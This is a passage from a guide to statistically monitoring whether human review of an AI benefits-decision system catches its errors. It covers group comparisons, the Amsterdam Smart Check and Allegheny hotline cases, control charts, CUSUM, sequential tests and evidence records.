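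Seeded cases give an answer sooner because every one contains an error. But planting 25 among 100 real claims in one month would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 4% to 23%, and caseworkers would start to expect errors in that group's files. Planting two a month would disturb the work much less and would raise the yearly total of real and seeded errors combined from 48 to about 72.

The agency could combine several small groups to get larger numbers, but the combined average may again hide a control that fails for one of them. Some statistical methods pull the estimate for a small group towards the overall rate. This reduces the effect of chance, but it also makes a group that really differs look more ordinary. The agency should publish the interval whichever method it uses, because a finding of no difference means little when the catch rate could be anything from 15% to 85%.

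Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem. If the agency compares 20 groups with the average and treats any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance as an alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, provided the comparisons are independent:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the comparisons, so each result has to pass a threshold of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real failures harder to detect. The agency's comparison of missed errors in groups A and B, with 600 files each, would then detect the difference in fewer than half of all months, while the comparison of catch rates would still detect it in most months.

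A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, accepts some false alarms but limits their share. The agency ranks its 20 results from the least to the most likely to have arisen by chance. It compares the first result's probability with a threshold of 0.25%, the second's with 0.5%, the third's with 0.75%, and so on. It finds the lowest-ranked result whose probability is at or below its threshold, then investigates that group and all those ranked above it. On average, at most about 5% of the groups it investigates should be false alarms.

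The number of groups grows quickly when the agency combines characteristics. Two sexes, five age bands and six nationalities make 60 groups, each with an average of about 167 claims and seven AI errors a month. The agency can't monitor all of them closely, so a sensible compromise is to choose a few in advance, based on how the control might fail, and set thresholds for them. It can search the rest for large gaps, but it should confirm any gap with a fresh month's data before calling it a failure.

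### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam compared groups both before and during the live use of its welfare model, Smart Check, so the case is unusually well documented. Smart Check scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home, so a wrong flag could do harm even if the city later paid the benefit. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

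Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists tested the city's model and its results. For its own fairness test, the city calculated the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

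The city then measured its own caseworkers the same way, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city could have concluded that dropping the model would remove the bias.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation. When they repeated the test, the gap between the two nationality groups had almost disappeared.

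In 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also flagged more applications than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

The reversal shows that passing a fairness test on old applications doesn't guarantee fair results on new ones. The size of the new bias is harder to judge, because a relative difference like 22% can't be interpreted well without the underlying counts. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. The 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.4 to 6.9 percentage points, so chance could explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6%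 of the women, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold score for flagging an application too low, which would explain the excess flags but not why the bias changed direction. According to the Pulitzer Center's story, caseworkers judged the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced their screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. The benefits agency can avoid this problem by sending a small random share of claims through the old process while it tests a new one.

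Lighthouse Reports found that the first model also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction for nationality made this worse. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, which was true of the tests before the pilot.

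### What equal and unequal rates can prove

Amsterdam's first model looks biased against either Dutch or non-Dutch applicants, depending on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
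| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

The measures disagree because the groups differ in how many applicants investigators considered worth investigating. The figures imply about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others. Let p be this share, D the share of flags that are wrong, and T the share of cases needing investigation that the model flags. The false positive rate, which is the share of people who needed no investigation but received a flag, is then

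$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{D}{1-D} \times T$$

If D and T are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a case that needs it. An organisation therefore has to decide which mistake matters most. Amsterdam chose to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It decided against comparing the share of flags that were wrong because it considered that measure too focused on the model's efficiency.

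The formula rules out equality on every measure at once, but improving accuracy for the worse-off group can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the tradeoff when it argues that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. If the benefits agency gave group B's claims to caseworkers who read the language, and they caught 81% of the AI's errors, wrongful denials and wrongful approvals in group B would both fall to about the same level as in group A, without making anyone in group A worse off.

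People can also reasonably disagree about what the difference between 47% and 60% means. Non-Dutch applicants may make more mistakes on complicated Dutch forms, in which case a model that finds those mistakes will flag these applicants more often. But the 60% comes from investigators' judgements, and the city admitted that its labelling method left room for subjective interpretation. If investigators were too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some flags counted as correct were wrong, and the true gap is larger than the table shows.

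The same disagreement arises over whether to adjust a gap for differences between groups. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies the Allegheny child-welfare hotline. Before the county introduced its risk tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Among reports with the same risk score, which the researchers calculated afterwards, the gap was six points. Among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, they estimate a gap of 8.8 to 10.5 points.

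The gap remains after either adjustment, so differences in risk don't fully explain it. The adjusted gaps are arguably fairer to the staff because they compare similar cases. A critic could reply that the score draws on a family's earlier contact with the authorities. If the authorities had watched Black families more closely, adjusting for the score would remove part of the discrimination the comparison is meant to find.

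Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. If 70% of group A and 80% of group B were entitled to benefits, an agency that paid 70% of claims in both groups would appear even-handed while wrongly refusing at least one in eight entitled people in group B. Agencies can also produce equal rates deliberately by refusing valid claims in one group.

Seeded cases test treatment more directly. The agency makes two copies of a file with the same planted error, changes only the claimant's name, and sends the copies to different caseworkers at random. Suppose that in 12 of 50 such pairs, caseworkers catch the error only in the copy with a name typical of group A, and in 2 pairs they catch it only in the copy with a name typical of group B. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. This test would not detect a problem with translated documents,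 because both copies contain the same papers.

The agency can decide whether the control has failed for group B by comparing the 70% of AI errors it claims caseworkers correct with the 25% they correct for these claimants. It doesn't need to establish whether anyone discriminated. The cause does matter for choosing a fix, such as better translations if payslips are being misread, or training if caseworkers are prejudiced.

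### Missing groups and missing outcomes

Amsterdam left gender and nationality out of its model, but error rates still differed between groups. Other characteristics can act as proxies because they tend to go with the omitted ones, as a postcode can go with ethnicity. The city discovered the gaps only because it had applicants' gender and nationality on record. Deleting that data would have hidden the bias without reducing it.

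Many organisations don't have such records. Since 1966, the US EEOC had required large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, and had used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. It voted to end the requirement in December 2026, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

An agency without group data could use a proxy to guess who belongs to which group, but wrong guesses mix the groups together. Suppose a list of postcodes picks out 80% of group B and, by mistake, 10% of group A. The people it picks out have 96 AI errors a month, of which caseworkers correct 42, or 44%. For everyone else, caseworkers correct 238 of 304, or 78%. The agency would see a gap of 35 percentage points instead of the actual 56. This example assumes that, within each group, caseworkers correct the same share of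 errors whatever the postcode. If they correct a smaller share on claims from poor districts in general, the measured gap will include that effect too.

Asking a random sample of claimants which group they belong to is usually better, although some won't answer. The agency can also let the body that holds the data do the calculation and release only the totals. Amsterdam couldn't legally give journalists its applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the number of right and wrong flags in each group. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required trusting the city, which could have sent false numbers. The journalists saw no sign that it did, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

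Knowing everyone's group is not enough to compare errors across groups if the agency knows the right answer for only some decisions. Amsterdam knew whether an investigation was deserved only for the people it had investigated, and they were not typical. More than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, although the city ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

Selective checking can even create a gap where none exists. Suppose 3% of the agency's payments are wrong in each group, but it investigates 10% of payments in group A and 20% in group B. It will find errors in 0.3% of all payments to group A and 0.6% of all payments to group B, and may conclude that group B cheats twice as much. If it then investigates group B more often, the apparent gap will grow. The officers avoid this in their audit by choosing files at random within each group, whether or not anyone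 suspected a problem.

### Whether reviewers narrow or widen a gap

Human review can make disparities between groups larger or smaller than they would be under the AI's recommendations alone. In the benefits agency, the AI has the same error rate in both groups, but human review creates a gap of 2.2 percentage points in the rate of wrong decisions. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that staff reduced a disparity at the Allegheny hotline. If staff had followed the tool, the share of children screened in for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was nine points.

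That April, the county sent the researchers new data, because one of the identifiers they had used sometimes mixed up different children. The researchers also changed which reports they left out, and the number of children in the analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated every calculation. The figures below come from the new data:

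| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The main finding still held. Staff reduced the tool's gap by more than ten points if, as the researchers assumed, the tool alone would have sent every high score for investigation. Under that policy, the county would also have investigated far more families of both races. Investigating only the cases that the tool labels mandatory would have produced a smaller gap, so part of the staff's apparent reduction depends on the hypothetical policy used for comparison.

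In the original analysis, the tool alone made the right prediction for 51.0% of children and staff did so for 46.5%. With the new data, staff were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. An agency that compares groups should expect some of its results to be equally sensitive to how it cleans its data, and should repeat the comparison with other reasonable cleaning choices before acting on it.

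Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared actual decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using reports from 2010 to 2020, and found that the tool reduced the gap in investigations by 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool, which calls for caution. The two findings are compatible, because staff using the tool can make fairer decisions than the tool would alone and more consistent decisions than they would without it.

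*Better Together?* (2025) also found, in a field experiment in child protection, that access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. However, only 4% of the children involved with child protection there were Black, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

Most of the hotline staff who discussed the matter with Cheng and colleagues had not been trying to reduce racial disparities, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research for general readers. They considered each family's situation as a whole and used old records to understand it rather than count them against the parents. One worker considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant. An agency can't assume that its reviewers will also reduce disparities. Cheng and colleagues cite a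 study of US bail hearings in which judges increased racial disparities by overriding an algorithm's recommendations.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct a discriminatory AI. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

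The researchers gave 460 participants no help, 474 the advice of a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 the advice of a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. They told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without an AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed their preference for women but did not reduce their preference for Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and disadvantaged Italian applicants. The AI therefore influenced whom people chose, even though they did not follow either kind closely. When it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

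Participants' own preferences also affected their decisions, to the same extent with either AI or with none. Those who preferred German applicants still favoured them after the researchers removed nationality from the AI's advice. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

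The experiment differs from caseworkers' review in ways that could matter. Participants earned only a few euros, knew six facts about each applicant and could not look for more evidence. The discriminatory AI also predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by always following it. But many employers have similar incentives, and few would warn their staff so plainly that an AI's advice might discriminate.

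Participants followed both AIs equally often, so an overall override rate would not have revealed which one discriminated. The benefits agency should calculate each gap twice, once from the AI's recommendations and once from the final decisions on the same audited claims. If the gap is larger after review, the agency should look for the cause among the caseworkers, their information or their instructions. If the gap is the same before and after, the review is not correcting the AI's bias, however many recommendations caseworkers change.

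## Telling a real change from chance over time

A monthly audit of 300 claims might find six errors in March and nine in April even if the caseworkers' review hasn't changed, because the officers draw different claims each month. The increase could also be an early sign of drift, a change over time in the cases, the model or the reviewers that makes earlier measurements unreliable. An agency that investigates every bad month will waste effort on false alarms, but waiting for certainty lengthens the detection delay, the time between a control's failure and the first alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a guide to monitoring AI in healthcare, recommends keeping false alarms below a chosen rate while making the delay as short as possible.

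### A control chart for the monthly audit

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The agency can use one by plotting each month's error rate against a limit that chance alone would rarely cross. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the baseline, which for the agency is 2.16%:

$$0.0216 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.0216 \times 0.9784}{300}} \approx 0.047$$

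A sample exceeds 4.7% only if it contains 15 or more errors. When the review works, this happens in about 0.26% of months, or once in 33 years on average. If caseworkers miss most of the AI's errors and overturn many correct recommendations, so that 696 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, the chart has about a 93% chance of raising an alarm in the first month.

Smaller failures take much longer to detect. Suppose a few caseworkers start skimming files and the error rate rises to 3%, which adds 84 wrong decisions a month. The monthly sample will then contain nine errors on average, and only 3.9% of samples will contain the 15 or more needed to trigger an alarm. The agency will wait about 26 months on average for an alarm, and by then it will have made over 2,000 extra wrong decisions.

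A lower limit shortens the wait but causes more false alarms:

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 3% | Chance of catching a rise to 7% in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more errors | 2.6 years | 5 months | 99% |
| 13 or more errors | 5.7 years | 8 months | 98% |
| 15 or more errors | 33 years | 26 months | 93% |
| CUSUM (explained below) | 40 years | 10 months | 70% |

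The agency has six indicators. If each gave a false alarm once every 2.6 years, managers would face one about every five months and might stop taking them seriously. With the usual limit, auditing 1,000 claims would let the agency detect a rise to 3% sooner, after six or seven months, but it would take more than three times as much work.

### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

The control chart is slow because the agency compares each month with the limit separately. Nine errors in one month are weak evidence of a change, but an average of nine a month over a year would be strong evidence. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines evidence from successive months. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, hospitals often use it to monitor surgeons' results.

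The agency keeps a running total C. Each month it adds the number of errors X, subtracts a reference value k, and resets the total to zero if the result is negative:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + X_t - k)$$

The reference value lies between the 6.48 errors the agency expects in a normal month and the nine it expects after the rise. The total therefore tends to fall when the review works and rise when it has weakened. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best value for detecting a rise from an error rate of p₀ to p₁ in samples of n cases:

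$$k = \frac{n \ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}}{\ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}} \approx 7.7$$

Rounding this to 8 makes the arithmetic easy and costs little. The agency raises the alarm when the total reaches 11. In this example, the error rate rises to 3% at the start of month 4:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 6 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
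| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

In month 2, the total rises to 1 because the officers find one error more than the reference value. In month 3 they find only five, so the total returns to zero. After the error rate rises, good months reduce the total but never return it to zero, and the alarm comes in month 12. No month has 15 errors, so the ordinary control chart would have raised no alarm. Bourazas estimates the start of the trouble as the month after the last zero, here month 4, so the agency can look for something that changed around that time.

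With these settings, the CUSUM chart takes about ten months on average to detect a rise to 3%, compared with 26 for the control chart, and has slightly fewer false alarms. It is slower to detect a sudden collapse, because raising the total from zero to 11 in a single month takes 19 errors. The agency can run both charts on the same audit and still expect a false alarm at most about once in 18 years.

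The CUSUM chart depends heavily on the baseline. With a year of audits, or 3,600 files, the agency can estimate an error rate of 2.16% only to within about half a percentage point. If the true rate had been 2.6% all along, the agency would get a false alarm roughly every three years. The calculation also assumes that one month's result doesn't influence the next. Bourazas gives an example in which half of each deviation carries over to the next sample, which shortens the average gap between false alarms from 200 samples to 38. A backlog that lasts all winter could have a similar effect on the agency's audits.

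After an alarm and a repair, the agency can restart the total at half the threshold instead of zero, so that a failed repair triggers another alarm sooner. In an example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, this reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.35 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

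False alarms add up over many months just as they do over many groups. If the agency runs an ordinary significance test on each month's audit at the common 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

False alarms still accumulate if a manager pools all the data since launch and tests the total every month. The chance of at least one is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty, and it keeps growing because random variation can push the result past the significance threshold at any test. A manager who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually get one, even if the review never changes.

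In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated yes/no results with a true rate of 60%. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound that should have been wrong at most 10% of the time. It met that target when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon exceeded 10%. A Bonferroni correction restored the guarantee but made real changes harder to detect.

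A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however often anyone looks. To monitor a system with one, the user chooses how large an increase in the error rate to tolerate. The alarm sounds when the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds the upper bound on the rate before launch by more than this tolerance. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever getting a false alarm remains below a limit the user also chooses.

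The tolerance matters because many changes are harmless. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits, some distortions barely affected the model's accuracy. Shifting the digits sideways, which people would hardly notice, reduced accuracy the most.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a related method called testing by betting. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is above an acceptable level ε. After each case, the stake changes, and after t cases it is

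$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i(z_i - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Here z is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier cases. If the error rate is at most ε, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The agency can therefore check the stake after every file and stop at any time.

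With ε at 2.16% and λ at 0.4, each wrong decision multiplies the stake by 1.39 and each right one multiplies it by 0.991. A month with six errors reduces the stake by 43%, while a month with nine increases it by 56%. Seven months with nine errors each would raise the stake from 1 to about 23, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

This test can become slow to raise an alarm after a long good period. A typical year with a working review would reduce the stake to less than 1% of its original value, and the agency would then need 18 months with nine errors each for the stake to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of them reaches 20. The guarantee then changes from a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm to an average of at least 20 time points between false alarms. If the bet stays the same size, this method is equivalent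 to a CUSUM chart that multiplies instead of adding.

If the monitor tracks the average error rate since launch, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do for gradually changing data, earlier good results can also hide harm. If the agency tolerates an increase of one percentage point and the error rate jumps to 7% after two good years, the average would take more than six months to exceed the limit, even if the officers checked every claim perfectly.

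All these tests need verified answers, which are expensive to obtain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to continuous monitoring. This is the method the officers could use to correct an AI judge's count of errors. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to images and verified the answer for one image for every 15 they left unverified. The model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method using only verified answers did so at about step 800, and one using no verified answers never did. The new method was about 40 steps faster, but it still raised the alarm about 160 steps late, and the researchers allowed a fairly high false-alarm probability of 25%.

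Organisations have been slow to use such methods. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that clinicians often check deployed systems manually and sporadically. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody had yet applied sequential methods to judging whether an organisation has enough evidence to govern its AI.

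### What to watch while the true outcomes are pending

If the officers finish auditing January's claims in the middle of March, every alarm comes at least six weeks late, whichever chart the agency uses. Appeals take even longer. Early results can also mislead, because by April, January's refusals will have had less time to be reversed than last year's, and fewer of them will have been. The agency should give each month the same follow-up time, for example by counting only reversals within 90 days of each decision.

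Meanwhile, it can watch proxies, which are quantities it can measure at once and which may change along with the error rate. Many organisations track the cases coming in or the scores the model gives them. A common measure, the population stability index (PSI), compares the share of cases in each category now, a, with the share in a baseline period, b:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

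The population stability index is zero if the share of cases in each bin is the same in both periods. By convention, analysts treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift.

A high PSI can be harmless. Suppose the agency's claims are normally 50% renewals, 40% new claims from people with wages and 10% from self-employed people. The error rates for final decisions in these groups are 1.5%, 2.25% and 5.1%, or 2.16% overall. Then a factory closes, and the shares become 25%, 70% and 5%. The PSI is 0.38, well above the threshold for a major shift, but the overall error rate is still only 2.2%, because the agency decides the extra claims about as accurately as the average claim.

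The opposite case, a failure that doesn't change the PSI, is more dangerous. If the caseworkers stop reading files while the same kinds of claims keep arriving, the PSI stays at zero. It would also stay at zero if Parliament changed the income rules and the AI kept applying the old ones, because the claims would look the same even though the right answers had changed.

Small samples also inflate the PSI. With ten categories and only 100 claims, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.09 on average, and a value above 0.1 in about a third of months. An agency that applied the conventional thresholds to a small group of claimants would often mistake chance variation for instability.

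*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) tests how much the numbers on a monitoring dashboard can fluctuate without a real change. Xu used data on 1.3 million US mortgages from 1999 to 2025 and models that predict which borrowers will repay early, usually because they refinance. Banks often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a borrower who repaid early had a higher score than one who didn't. Xu kept each month's scores and number of early repayments but redrew which loans were repaid early, using a fixed relationship between score and outcome. For a model retrained every January, the redraws reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% from 2016 to 2025.

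A manager who investigated every dip in the AUC would therefore spend much of the time on changes in the set of loans on the books and the number repaid. The PSI can't supply the missing information because its formula doesn't use outcomes, so it would have had the same value in every redraw.

Xu instead monitors two things separately: whether the overall number of early repayments matches the predictions, and how strongly the scores are related to early repayment. For a model left unchanged after 2015, the first monitor raised an alarm in January 2018 and the second in April 2018. When Xu simulated an unchanged relationship, the second monitor raised a false alarm in only about 2% of runs. An alarm from the first monitor is a reason to adjust the predicted level, while one from the second is a reason to review the model itself. Both monitors need the actual outcomes, so they can't raise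 an alarm until those arrive.

The agency should treat an input shift as a reason to audit the affected claims sooner, not as evidence that the control has failed. If self-employed claims double, the officers can re-decide an extra sample of them. Proxies closer to the review, such as the share of acceptances made in under a minute, are more useful because they can change when caseworkers change how they review claims.

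### When decisions change the outcomes

Even complete outcome data can mislead if the system's decisions helped cause the outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two examples from hospitals. In one, a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, so staff intervene and the patient stays well, which makes the prediction look wrong. In the other, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that the patient will die, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look right.

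A successful system can appear to fail when staff act on its predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would return to hospital without help. Of the 900 patients it doesn't flag, another 40 would return. Nurses phone the flagged patients and prevent 20 readmissions. The share of flagged patients who return falls from 40% to 20%, and the share of all readmissions that the model flagged falls from 50% to 33%. A manager who sees only these figures might switch off the system, even though it has helped keep 20 people out of hospital.

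*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that, conversely, a model can harm patients and still distinguish well between good and bad outcomes after deployment. In some situations, a lower AUC after deployment is a good sign. The paper also shows that a model whose predicted probabilities are accurate both before and after deployment isn't useful for deciding on treatment. If acting on the predictions had changed patients' outcomes, the original probabilities would no longer be accurate.

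Decisions can also prevent anyone from discovering an error. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it usually tests its model on those it accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) measured the effect of this bias in an experiment that included the outcomes of rejected applicants. A model's bad rate (the share of accepted borrowers who don't repay) appeared to be about 1.4% when the model was tested on previously accepted clients, but was about 21% when it scored new applications.

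Testing on accepted clients may not show which of several models is best. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) ranked models by their AUC on accepted loans and by their AUC on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.0009, so a lender choosing a model by its AUC on accepted loans would have done no better than picking at random.

One remedy is to exempt a random group of cases from the system's decisions. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that the control group of a randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance. In the readmission example, the hospital could leave 20 of the 100 flagged patients without a phone call. About eight would return, which matches the model's original 40%, but phone calls would have prevented four of those readmissions. The estimate would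 also be rough, with a 95% interval from 22% to 61%. A hospital could hardly justify withholding sepsis treatment in this way, but a lender might accept the cost of approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse.

The effect of decisions on outcomes may change over time, so *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests setting aside a batch of cases at regular intervals to retest whether the decisions are altering the outcomes.

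The benefits agency is in a better position than a hospital or a lender. A claimant's entitlement on the day of the decision depends on the evidence in the file, and paying or refusing the claim doesn't change it. The officers can also re-decide refused claims as easily as paid ones.

The agency would lose this advantage if it retrained the model on the caseworkers' final decisions as though they were all correct. If caseworkers had stopped changing the model's recommendations, the model would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

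## Keeping claims about a control tied to current evidence

If a journalist asks the benefits agency how it controls its AI, the press office will probably answer that human review catches the system's errors. No audit could confirm or refute that answer, because it leaves out how many errors, in which claims and when. An auditor could check this version:

> Between January and March 2026, caseworkers who reviewed every recommendation by model 4.1 on new claims and renewals corrected 70% of the wrong recommendations (95% interval 61% to 77%). The agency will withdraw this statement if the evidence no longer supports a correction rate of at least 60%.

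The figures come from three monthly audits of 1,000 random claims each. The officers found 120 wrong recommendations, of which caseworkers had corrected 84.

The 60% threshold is lower than the 70% the agency has claimed. An audit that finds a catch rate of exactly 70% neither refutes nor supports the claim "at least 70%", because the true rate could easily be 65%. The agency can be confident only that the rate is at least the lower end of the interval. To support "at least 65%" with the same catch rate, it would need about 325 AI errors, or eight months of audits. By then the oldest results might come from a different model and different caseworkers, so the agency has to balance the precision of its estimate against how recent the evidence is.

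### The evidence record

The agency should keep a record behind each claim, so that anyone who repeats the claim can see what supports it and for how long. For the caseworkers' review, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Caseworkers correct at least 60% of the AI's wrong recommendations and wrongly change at most 1.5% of its correct ones |
| Control | One caseworker reviews each recommendation before the decision takes effect, using checklist 3 |
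| Population | All new claims and renewals |
| System | Model 4.1, prompt 12, review screen 7 |
| Reviewers | 20 caseworkers, all trained on checklist 3 |
| Period | Decisions from 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
| Result | Catch rate 70% (84 of 120; 61% to 77%). False override rate 1.0% (29 of 2,880; 0.7% to 1.4%) |
| Method | Random audit of 3,000 finished claims; two officers decided each one without seeing the earlier decisions |
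| Measured by | Audit office, which doesn't report to the head of claims |
| Known gaps | No separate catch rate for small groups of claimants |
| Signed | 15 May 2026 |
| Expires | 31 August 2026 |
| Void earlier if | The model, prompt, review screen or benefit rules change; more than 5 of the 20 caseworkers leave; any claim type's share of all claims moves by more than 10 percentage points; the seeded cases trigger an alarm |
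| Who acts | Head of claims |

The entry for the system matters because results from one version may not apply to the next. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 requires makers of autonomous products to link indicator data to the configuration that produced them. The standard also requires makers to consider, with each software update, whether the indicators need updating.

The expiry date depends on how quickly the control might fail and how soon new evidence can be ready. The officers need about six weeks to finish an audit, so the results for April to June should be ready in mid-August, two weeks before the old record expires. If the review fails once every 24 months on average, there is a 19% chance that it fails between the end of March and the end of August. If the record lasted a year, the chance would be 39%. The monthly seeded cases would reveal some of these failures sooner.

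Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt creates a new prompt, but a fresh audit would be a waste of time. Someone outside the team that wants to launch the change still has to decide that it is harmless and write down why.

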